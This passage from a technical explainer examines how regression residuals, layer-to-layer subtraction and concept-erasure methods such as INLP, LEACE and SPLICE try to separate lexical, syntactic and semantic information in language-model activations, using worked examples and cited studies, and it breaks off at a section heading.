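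Psycholinguists had the same problem with single variables. Some of them dealt with correlated predictors by regressing one on the other and using the residual in its place, which they call residualising. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, examined the consequences with data from ten people who each read seven sentences. They predicted reading time from the number of words and the number of new arguments (roughly, the participants a sentence introduces), which had a correlation of 0.70:

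| Regression | Seconds per word | Seconds per new argument |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor at a time | 0.44 | 1.51 |
| Both predictors | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Both, with the number of words residualised | 0.32 | 1.51 |

Residualising the number of words against new arguments left the coefficient for the number of words unchanged. The coefficient for new arguments returned to its value as the only predictor, because all the shared variance was now assigned to new arguments. Residualising each predictor against the other would not have helped either, because the two residuals then have a correlation of −0.70.

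Wurm and Fisicaro object to treating a residual as a purified version of the original variable. In an example they borrow from Breaugh, taller basketball players get more rebounds, but not if one controls for weight. Residual height measures how much taller a player is than others who weigh the same, so a very tall and heavy player can score zero. Similarly, a token with plenty of syntactic structure can have a syntactic residual close to zero if that structure is typical for the word.

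How much this matters depends on how much of the original is left. *Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends reporting the variance that a residual shares with the original variable, so that readers can judge whether the two are likely to reflect the same thing. For a least-squares fit, this share is $1 - R^2$, which is 18% in the correlated example. He and colleagues don't report the explained variance for their three regressions, so we don't know whether the reasoning embedding keeps half of layer 30's variance or 1% of it.

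### How lexical information gets past the subtraction

The later parts come out too small because the subtraction also removes information they share with the earlier ones. Ridge penalties and imperfect measurements make the later parts too large, since some of the earlier information remains after the subtraction.

In the example with correlated features, a ridge penalty of $\alpha = 0.25n$ divides the slope by 1.25, reducing it from 1.1 to 0.88. The residual is now $0.6s - 0.08l$, and its covariance with $l$ is 1.1 − 0.88 = 0.22, which is a correlation of 0.39. Most of it comes from $s$, because the penalty removes less of the structure that overlaps with words. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the residual has kept too much of the vocabulary or a more appropriate amount of the structure.

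With many dimensions, the penalty doesn't affect all of them equally. Along a principal direction of the predictor with variance $\lambda$, it multiplies the least-squares coefficients by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha/n}$$

With the penalty above, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its coefficient, while a direction with variance 0.01 keeps only 4%. Nearly everything that depends on the second direction remains in the residual. If layer 6 stores an unusual grammatical distinction in such a low-variance direction, the "meaning" embedding will probably contain it.

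Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose we can only observe $l$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The slope is again 1.1/1.25 = 0.88, and the residual again has a covariance of 0.22 with the true $l$. With a fixed $\alpha$, the penalty matters less as $n$ increases, but a larger sample of equally noisy measurements doesn't change the slope.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. Sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it feels, which have a reliability of 0.4 (40% of their variance reflects the real temperature), leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 simulations of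 120 days each, this misleading correlation was statistically significant 92% of the time.

Larger samples make such false findings more likely because whatever the control variable failed to remove becomes easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 25% with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, compared with the usual target of 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%.

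Layer 0 is an imperfect measure of lexical information. The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, and the static embedding of the last piece doesn't identify the word. Later layers have to identify it by combining information from several positions, so the word's identity is new relative to layer 0 and goes into the "syntactic" embedding. The same applies to words with unrelated meanings, such as "bear". The meaning depends on context, so the algorithm counts the difference as syntactic, though a linguist might call it lexical.

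### Relations that are not straight lines

Let the later layer also contain the square of the lexical feature:

$$h = 0.8\,l + 0.6\,s + 0.5\,l^2$$

If $l$ has a normal distribution, $l$ and $l^2$ are uncorrelated, because for every positive value of $l$ there is an equally likely negative one with the same square. Since $l$ and $s$ are also independent, the slope is still 0.8, and the whole term $0.5l^2$ stays in the residual. This term has a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.36 for the structural term, so more than half of the "syntactic" residual's variance depends only on the word, even though the residual's correlation with $l$ is exactly zero.

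The feed-forward network in each layer computes nonlinear functions of its input, so terms like this should be common. For example, between layers 0 and 6 the model might look up a fact about each word, such as that "oven" refers to a kitchen appliance, and write it into the stream. The fact depends only on the word. But a vocabulary has many more entries than the 5,120 dimensions of an embedding, so a linear map can't reproduce an arbitrary set of facts for all of them. Whatever the map misses stays in the syntactic embedding. Subtracting each word's average layer-6 activation instead would remove these facts, at least for words that occur often enough in the transcripts to give a reliable average.

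Li and Subramani's probing results provide some evidence that real models work like this. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, while inflection does not. If so, a linear regression between two deep layers will have trouble removing word identity, and we would expect it to handle plurals and tenses better.

Making the regression nonlinear would create another problem. Layer 30 is a nonlinear function of layer 20 at all positions in the context. A flexible enough regression with access to those positions could in principle predict layer 30 perfectly, and the reasoning embedding would be zero. There is a residual only because the predictor is limited, in this case to a linear function of one token's activation.

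### Are the parts uncorrelated with each other?

He and colleagues argue that all four embeddings are approximately orthogonal, meaning that every coordinate of one is nearly uncorrelated with every coordinate of the others across the tokens of the dataset. Even without a ridge penalty, the least-squares proof covers only one of the six pairs, the lexical and syntactic embeddings, because the lexical embedding is layer 0 and the syntactic residual is uncorrelated with layer 0.

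The other pairs are uncorrelated only if a further condition holds. For example, the reasoning residual is uncorrelated with layer 20, but the meaning embedding is layer 20 minus a prediction from layer 6. The reasoning residual is therefore uncorrelated with the meaning embedding only if it is also uncorrelated with that prediction.

The researchers observe that once a feature has reached saturation, probe accuracy stays stable in deeper layers. They infer that later layers retain the information from earlier ones, so predicting layer 30 from layer 20 alone works about as well as predicting it from layers 0, 6 and 20 together. Finally, they note that the residual of the joint regression is uncorrelated with all three layers and therefore with any linear combination of them, including the other embeddings.

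The last step is correct. The inference from stable accuracy is the weak point, as another constructed example shows. Let $l$, $s$ and $m$ be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let each layer contain one number:

| Layer | Content | Accuracy of a probe for the sign of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $l$ | 50% |
| 6 | $l + s$ | 75% |
| 20 | $s + m$ | 75% |

Somewhere between layers 6 and 20, the model has deleted $l$ and added $m$. The first regression leaves exactly $s$, as it should. The second has a slope of 0.5, and its residual is

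$$m + 0.5\,s - 0.5\,l$$

The residual is uncorrelated with layer 6 because the contributions of $s$ and $l$ cancel out. But its correlation is 0.41 with the syntactic embedding and −0.41 with the lexical embedding. Two of the three pairs are correlated even though probe accuracy for $s$ was constant from layer 6 onwards.

A real activation has 5,120 dimensions, so layer 6 might store $l$ and $s$ in separate directions. The regression could then subtract both fully, and the correlations would disappear. But stable accuracy doesn't show that this happens throughout the space. The syntax probes cover 29 tasks, each with a single yes-or-no answer. If each probe uses one direction, their accuracy is evidence about at most 29 directions out of 5,120. The probes also test only the last token of isolated sentences, while the regressions use every token of a conversation. No probe measured how well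 deeper layers retain the lexical information from layer 0, and the results of Li and Subramani give the most reason for doubt about this retention.

Researchers could settle the question by running the joint regression. To get the reasoning embedding, they would predict layer 30 from layers 0, 6 and 20 at once, with 15,360 predictors and 160,000 tokens. Apart from the effect of the ridge penalty, this would make the embeddings uncorrelated on that sample by construction. A result nearly the same as with layer 20 alone would also confirm the original argument.

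### What the cosines measure

The numerical evidence for separation comes from comparing each token's vectors with one another. He and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair, which is 1 or −1 if the vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular, and averaged its absolute value over tokens. The average was 0.751 for the original activations at layers 20 and 30, and at most 0.045 for any pair of residual embeddings.

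To judge whether 0.045 is small, we need to know what unrelated vectors would give. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected absolute cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

With $d = 5{,}120$, this is 0.011. The largest average is therefore about four times the value for random directions. Activations don't use all dimensions equally, so this need not mean that the embeddings are related. Unrelated vectors spread evenly over about 314 dimensions would also have an average absolute cosine of 0.045. By this measure, the residuals point in nearly unrelated directions.

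But perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. Suppose that a token's syntactic embedding is $(x, 0)$ and its meaning embedding is $(0, x)$. Their cosine is 0 for every token, although each embedding determines the other. Conversely, suppose the embeddings are $(x, 0)$ and $(y, 0)$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and each is either 1 or −1. They share no information, but their absolute cosine is 1 for every token.

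Orthogonality across samples and orthogonality within a token thus don't imply each other. He and colleagues support the first with the argument about stable accuracy and the second with measurements. Testing whether two embeddings share linear information would require trying to predict one from the other on new text. The paper's probes on the residuals partly test this, but only for the properties in the three datasets.

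The high cosines before subtraction are also less informative than they seem. Layer 30 is the sum of layer 20 and the outputs of ten more layers, so we would expect the two vectors to point in similar directions unless those outputs are large. A few extreme coordinates can also make the cosine high. For example, two vectors whose first coordinate is 100 and whose other 5,119 coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random would have a cosine of about 0.66, even though they agree beyond chance only in the first coordinate. If such a coordinate is large for most tokens, subtracting only the average activation could therefore reduce the cosine considerably without separating any linguistic features.

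### A few tokens with enormous activations

Coordinates like this exist in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe massive activations as unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Studies they cite found that these values can be nearly independent of the text and that they attract attention from other tokens. They often occur at the first token of a text.

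The researchers measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of several models, with contexts of up to 128 tokens, they found:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
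| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

In GPT-2, a single token at the start of each text accounts for the great majority of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding that token makes almost no difference, so other tokens must have massive activations too. At layer 7 of a related model, Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extremely large activations reduced the component's share of the variance from 99.71% to 2.91%.

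Delisle and Tan did not examine Qwen2.5-14B, the model used for the decomposition, but it is in the same family as the 7B model. If the two models behave similarly, that has several consequences for the subtraction.

One is that explained variance becomes nearly useless, as in the earlier example where one dimension outweighed 99 others. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all directions other than the first component together account for only about a thousandth of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on this model that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. A regression from layer 20 to layer 30 could explain as much of the total variance and still leave plenty of layer 20's information in the residual. Anyone who reports the explained variance of such regressions should therefore also calculate it without the dominant component.

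The first component's variance is also a poor guide to how much linguistic information it contains. Delisle and Tan tried to predict how often a token occurs from the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. The first component alone explained 0.000 of the variance in token frequency, while the activations without it explained 0.916.

Massive activations can distort the regression. Suppose 99.2% of tokens follow $y = 0.5x$, with $x$ having a variance of 1, and the remaining 0.8% have $x = y = 100$. Because least squares minimises squared errors, the few extreme tokens determine the slope, which is 0.99. The residual for an ordinary token is then about $-0.49x$ plus a constant. This residual is uncorrelated with $x$ across the whole sample, as the proof requires, but has a perfect negative correlation with $x$ among the ordinary tokens. A regression with 5,120 predictors can often fit the extreme tokens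 using separate directions, so the problem may not affect most of the space. Refitting the regressions without the extreme tokens would test this.

Massive activations may also enter the syntactic embedding. They are absent at the start of the network. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance is 5% in the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. A static embedding doesn't indicate whether its token comes first in the text, so a regression from layer 0 can't predict an enormous value that occurs only at that position. If Qwen2.5-14B has massive activations by layer 6, and the data includes first positions, much of the variance in the "syntactic" embedding could come from a signal unrelated to grammar.

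### What else is in a residual

The residual contains everything the later layer adds that the earlier layer doesn't predict, even if it doesn't belong to the category the residual is named after. Between layers 0 and 6, the largest addition is probably context. For example, in "The bear slept", the layer-6 activation of "slept" may contain the fact that the previous word was "bear". This is lexical information about a different token, so subtracting what layer 0 explains at "slept" removes it only to the extent that "slept" predicts "bear". The syntactic embedding can therefore contain word identities as well as structure.

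Activations also contain information that fits none of the four categories. Delisle and Tan used ridge regression to predict several quantities from the middle-layer activations of eight models and tested the predictions on new articles. The predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position in the text, 62% to 76% in the model's uncertainty about the next token, and 20% to 55% in how surprising the actual next token was to the model.

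How much of the position signal remains in the residuals depends on how the researchers divided the transcripts. If they cut them into blocks of 50 tokens, position runs from 1 to 50, and layer 0 contains little or no information about it in models that don't add it to the embedding. If they moved a 50-token window forward with each word, nearly every token of interest is the fiftieth, so its position hardly varies. The data then also excludes the first tokens, which have massive activations.

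Predictions about the next word are harder to avoid, because the model is trained to make them. As depth increases, the activation has to change from representing the current word to letting the model predict the next one. Each of the three residuals probably contains a stage of this change. For example, "so we got back in the car and drove to the" requires little deduction, but layers 21 to 30 still process its last token and may well narrow down the possible destinations. The algorithm would store the result in the reasoning embedding. To find out how much of that embedding is next-word prediction, one could add the model's uncertainty and its most likely next words to the predictors, and measure how much of the residual is left.

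## Erasing a labelled property and what the theorems guarantee

In layer-to-layer regression, researchers find out what they have separated only after the subtraction. They can instead choose a property first, such as a word's part of speech, grammatical number or depth in the syntax tree. They label every word with that property, then change the activations until a linear probe can no longer predict the label. If this works perfectly, it splits each activation into a part that contains only the property and a part that contains everything else.

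### Projecting out one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Set the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vector $w$ to zero, which turns $x$ into $x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop once none beats guessing the most common label.

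For a yes-or-no property, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender associations from static word embeddings, using 7,500 words with a strong male association, 7,500 with a strong female one and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy at first and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds.

A constructed example shows why a single round may not be enough. Let an activation have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean 0, variance 2 each and a covariance of 1. The label $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. The best least-squares probe is

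$$\hat z = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$$

Although $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the label, the probe uses it because subtracting some of it cancels noise it shares with $x_1$. INLP therefore removes the direction (2, −1), which leaves only $x_1 + 2x_2$. This still has a correlation of 0.27 with the label, so a second round removes it too, leaving nothing.

### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear erasure holds exactly when activations and labels have zero covariance. For categories such as noun and verb, this means every category has the same average activation.

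To see why, let $z_k$ be 1 for tokens in category $k$ and 0 for all others. Let $p_k$ be the category's share of tokens, $\mu_k$ its average activation and $\mu$ the average over all tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z_k) = p_k(\mu_k - \mu)$$

which is zero for every category only if all the averages are equal.

Suppose every category has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a category is its output at that category's average activation, so the average output is also the same for every category. The losses researchers usually minimise when training probes are convex, which means that replacing a set of outputs with their average can't increase the average loss. The probe therefore does no better than one that ignores the activation and always gives this average output.

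If some covariance is not zero, a logistic regression probe can beat the constant guess, which predicts every category with its overall frequency. When the probe's weights are all zero and it makes this guess, the derivative of its loss with respect to the weights for category $k$ is $-\mathrm{Cov}(x, z_k)$. This is nonzero for at least one category, so a small change in the weights reduces the loss. For a numerical property such as tree depth, the theorem holds for probes that minimise squared error.

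The condition about convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose each token is represented by one number, and there are equally many nouns and verbs. All nouns are at 0, three quarters of the verbs are at −1, and the rest are at 3. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of the tokens correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear probe can still have a good AUROC, a score for how well it ranks pairs of examples, when the averages are equal.

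### The smallest sufficient change

If an eraser multiplies activations by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant, their covariance with the labels changes from $\Sigma_{xz}$ to $P\Sigma_{xz}$. Any $P$ that makes this zero will do, including the one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the eraser of this kind with the smallest mean squared change. If the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$ is invertible, its formula is

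$$r(x) = x - \Sigma_{xz}\left(\Sigma_{xz}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xz}\right)^{+}\Sigma_{xz}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. The last part, $\Sigma_{xz}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x-\mu)$, is the best linear prediction of the label from the activation. So LEACE first predicts the label, then regresses the activation on this prediction and keeps the residual.

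This also explains why the change is minimal. Any linear combination of the activation's coordinates has the same covariance with the predicted label as with the true one, so each new coordinate must be uncorrelated with the prediction to be uncorrelated with the label. The closest linear combination that meets this condition is the old coordinate minus its regression on the prediction.

In the two-coordinate example, three ways of removing the covariance with the label give different results:

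| Method | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $(0.5x_2,\; x_2)$ | 1.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(0,\; x_2)$ | 2.0 |
| Subtracting the regression on the true label | $(x_1 - z,\; x_2)$ | 1.0 |

Orthogonal projection sets $x_1$ to zero. LEACE replaces it with $0.5x_2$, the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$, which is uncorrelated with the label because $x_2$ is. LEACE therefore removes $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which has a variance of 1.5. The label explains 1.0 of this variance, and the remaining 0.5 has no linear relation to the label, so LEACE also removes some variation unrelated to the labelled property.

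LEACE usually removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that can be needed to make the average activations for 18 tags equal. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. When they erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

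For two categories, projecting out the difference between their averages is even simpler and also satisfies the theorem. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection prevents linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the similarities between other words less.

### When subtracting a label reveals it

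Subtracting the regression on the true label has the lowest cost in the table, but it requires knowing the label of every new activation. It can also add information about the label that the activation did not contain.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, studied the common practice in medical research of regressing each feature on a nuisance variable, such as age, and giving the residuals to a machine-learning model. In their most extreme test, they used the label the model had to predict, whether a bank customer would open a term deposit, as the nuisance variable. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and 0.98 on the residuals, although the features had barely changed. They then shuffled each feature across customers to remove any real information about the label. The AUROC was 0.48 on the shuffled features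 and 0.99 on their residuals.

For a label with two values, the regression subtracts each group's average. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. The residuals are −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group, and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second, so each residual identifies its group. In the preprint, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) started with a feature that had the same average in both groups, which leaked nothing. Swapping two of its values raised the AUROC after subtraction to 1.00.

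Subtracting the label improved the scores of nonlinear models on five to eight of ten standard datasets, depending on the model. Logistic regression scored lower, as it should. When the nuisance variables were only partly correlated with the label, Hamdan and colleagues found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes suspected leakage in a real study, where predictions of test results became slightly worse when the researchers stopped removing sex, age and education.

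Activations take many more distinct values than a yes-or-no feature, so this leak may be weaker in language models. But Hamdan and colleagues found that features with a skewed distribution can leak too. LEACE can't cause this leak, because its output depends only on the activation and so can't contain more information about the label than the activation did. This guarantee doesn't cover a residual between two layers, which also depends on the earlier activation.

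### Information that survives

In the experiment with gendered words, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance. This was expected, because Ravfogel and colleagues had aimed only to defeat linear classifiers. Subject-verb agreement could survive in the same way. In the earlier example, the activation held the number of the subject and that of the verb in separate coordinates, and no straight line separated correct from incorrect sentences. If all four combinations of singular and plural are equally common, both groups have an average of (0, 0). LEACE would therefore leave these activations unchanged, although the next feed-forward network could determine the agreement from them.

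Equal averages over a whole dataset also don't imply equal averages within a part of it. Suppose an activation is +1 for plural nouns and singular verbs, and −1 for singular nouns and plural verbs. If all four groups are equally large, grammatical number is uncorrelated with the activation, but a linear probe trained only on nouns is always right. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of gender, which may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. To address this, they trained the classifier in each round on one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* replaces the single condition on the whole dataset with a separate condition for each group.

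The theorem applies to one set of activations, usually from a single layer. If we erase number from the activation of "cats" in "two cats" at layer 10, the activation of "two" still indicates a plural, and attention in layer 11 can copy that information back to "cats". To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the property at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser for the first layer and apply it, run the next layer on the changed activations, fit an eraser there, and repeat this for each later layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model could fail, because each erasure changes the activations in later layers. Even with concept scrubbing, a layer can reconstruct the property from nonlinear traces and use it before the next eraser removes the result.

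The theorem also applies only to the labels the researcher supplies. For concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues used software to add part-of-speech tags to about four million tokens. If the software makes mistakes, some information about the true part of speech can remain after erasure.

Erasing one property also removes part of any other property that correlates with it, as taking regression residuals does. If a lexical and a structural feature have a correlation of 0.5, erasing the lexical feature removes a quarter of the structural feature's variance. Using labels instead of layers to define what to remove doesn't settle whether the shared information is lexical or structural.

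### Probes that use the wrong features

Another weakness of INLP is that it removes whatever its classifiers use, which can include information about other tasks. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use another task's coordinates even when the activation has separate coordinates for the property to be removed and those are enough to predict the property perfectly.

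Suppose the first coordinate of each activation belongs to the task and the second to the property. Activations with the property are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and those without it are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3), with all four equally common. The second coordinate alone separates the two groups, but many classifiers are trained to place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. This distance is 1 using the second coordinate alone and 1.41 using the sum of both, so such a classifier gives the two coordinates equal weight.

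INLP then projects out the sum. This moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, (0, 0), so a task classifier that relies on the first coordinate can no longer distinguish them. The property is still partly predictable from the remaining dimension, so the next round removes that dimension too.

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on tweets, on synthetic sentences and on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. For the sentence pairs, the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. They first trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the property, so it could not help predict the task label. Removing the property should then have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

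Accuracy on the synthetic sentences eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. It also fell to chance on contradictions whenever the property and the task were correlated, and to below 60% on the two sets of tweets. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On synthetic data in which the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the task classifier's accuracy began to drop at the 27th recorded step. By then, changing the property in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

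Kumar and colleagues found similar failures when they trained a network to hide the property from an opposing classifier, and they conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in this way. Their proofs assume fixed activations, but their experiments don't depend on the proofs' assumptions.

LEACE avoids the error in the constructed example. The average activation is (0, 2) with the property and (0, −2) without it, so only the second coordinate differs and LEACE doesn't change the first. But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together make up three quarters of the data, the averages differ in both coordinates. LEACE then moves (1, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −3) to (1.5, −1.5), so the first coordinate, which the task uses and which was 1 for both points, now depends on the property. Using averages instead of a probe's weights prevents unnecessary damage, but not the damage due to a real correlation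 between the property and the task coordinate.

Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, respond to another criticism, that repeated projections shrink activations towards zero. They use a neural network as the probe and move each activation to the nearest point on a local linear approximation of the probe's decision boundary. This doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, but the method still depends on a probe, so it could use the wrong features.

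### Protecting a second property

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second label $y$ for information that should survive. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the smallest change that satisfies both

$$P\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, let $y$ have a covariance of 1 with each coordinate. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $0.5x_2$, which halves the first coordinate's covariance with $y$. SPLICE gives $(x_2, x_2)$, which preserves both covariances but has a mean squared change of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

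These differences between LEACE, SPLICE and orthogonal projection don't matter if the probe is retrained after erasure. All three leave a vector that depends only on $x_2$, so a new probe can extract the same information from each. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for linear models retrained without a penalty on the weights, provided that the erasers remove the same directions. The choice of eraser matters mainly when the model that uses the activation stays fixed, as it does in most interventions on a language model.

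They tested this by removing gender stereotypes from the last layer of Llama models while trying to keep factual gender. A word such as "plumber" has a high stereotype score for men, while "waiter" has a high factual score. Before erasure, raising the stereotype score by one multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. All three methods in the study reduced this to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. The corresponding multipliers for the factual score were:

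| Model | No erasure | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more factual information than LEACE in every model, but it didn't keep that information's influence constant. The multiplier rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses it in the same way. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

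Another way to limit damage is to keep the changed activations close to the region where natural ones lie. *MANCE* (2026) adds this restriction to earlier erasers and reports that it makes the changes more precise in a wide range of settings.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

To prevent any probe from recovering information about the label $z$, an eraser must make the activation $x$ statistically independent of $z$. This requires every function of $x$ to have zero covariance with every function of $z$, which is a stronger condition than zero covariance between $x$ and $z$ themselves.

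Several earlier methods map activations to a large set of nonlinear features and apply linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this only stops readers that are linear in those features. Their method trains a series of networks, each reducing a measure of dependence that covers a broad class of functions, while a second term in the objective protects useful information. In their experiments, it retained more task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. The losses were smaller for more capable language models, whose activations seem to keep different properties further apart. *MANCE* notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case it can't simply be put back into the language model.

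Some loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states a bound on how much information about an activation $x$ can remain in its erased version $r(x)$ once all information about a property $a$ is gone:

$$I(r(x); x) \le H(x \mid a)$$

The left-hand side is the information that remains, in bits, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation for someone who already knows the property. For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for nouns and two for verbs. Identifying an activation takes 2 bits, and part of speech accounts for 1, so at most 1 bit can remain if part of speech is fully erased. An eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about part of speech.

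An eraser can reach the bound here by giving each noun the same code as one of the verbs. Any such pairing of nouns with verbs reaches the bound, but the choice of pairing would certainly matter to a language model that has to continue from the result. The bound therefore limits how much information can survive, and an eraser can reach it while scrambling what the model needs.

In tests on synthetic data, the paper's eraser reached the bound when the groups' distributions had the same shape. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but left the property recoverable, while two earlier nonlinear methods erased the property but lost most of the other information. The proof requires knowing the distributions, but for real embeddings the researchers had to estimate them from samples.

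Researchers disagree about how far nonlinear erasure can go. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can defeat every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees against nonlinear readers under two conditions. The network's internal code must be independent of the property, and the code and the property together must suffice to reconstruct the activation. A trained network will usually meet both conditions only approximately.

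Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would not remove word identity and leave all syntactic information intact. If it makes activations fully independent of word identity, whatever remains must have the same distribution for every word. A plain marker for "this is a verb" can't remain, because "sleep" is often a verb and "the" never is. Linear erasure removes less. It only makes the marker's average the same for every word, so the activation can still show that "bear" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in another. But the marker can still vary more for some words than for others, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference to tell "bear" from "the".

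## Averaging over sentences that share structure or meaning

Erasing a property requires a label for every token. The structure or meaning of a whole sentence is hard to capture in a label, but it is fairly easy to write other sentences that share it. If we average the activations of many sentences with the same structure and unrelated content, the resulting centroid should keep the structure while the content cancels out. The centroid of several translations of one sentence should keep the meaning while the grammar of the individual languages cancels out.

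### What survives an average

Suppose that $k$ sentences share a structure, and sentence $i$ has the activation

$$h_i = s + c_i$$

where $s$ is the contribution of the shared structure and $c_i$ that of the sentence's own content. If the contents are independent and have an average of zero, the variance of the content left in the centroid is $1/k$ of its value for one sentence. With ten sentences, a tenth remains.

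The contents won't cancel if sentences with the same structure tend to be about similar things. "We must carefully observe the rules", "You could neatly arrange the items" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks" have the same sequence of parts of speech, and all are about what people could or should do. Averaging over more such sentences won't remove this common content from the centroid.

Averaging over translations works only if the model represents a meaning in a similar way in each language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested this with single words in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They gave Llama 2 7B a few example translations and then a word to translate, such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. At the last token of that word, they replaced the activations from a chosen layer upwards with activations for another concept, such as "book", averaged over several language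 pairs. If the replacement began in the first half of the network, the model mostly answered with the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over languages even improved the translations. Dumas and colleagues argue that if concepts were entangled with languages, the average would be an incoherent mixture that the model couldn't use. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) adds that such experiments also require the output language itself to be aligned with the shared concept space.

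Some of the improvement may come from resolving ambiguity, since "bank" can mean the side of a river but the French "banque" can't. A single word also has no sentence structure to average out, so these results support averaging over translated sentences only by analogy.

### Building syntactic averages in GPT-2

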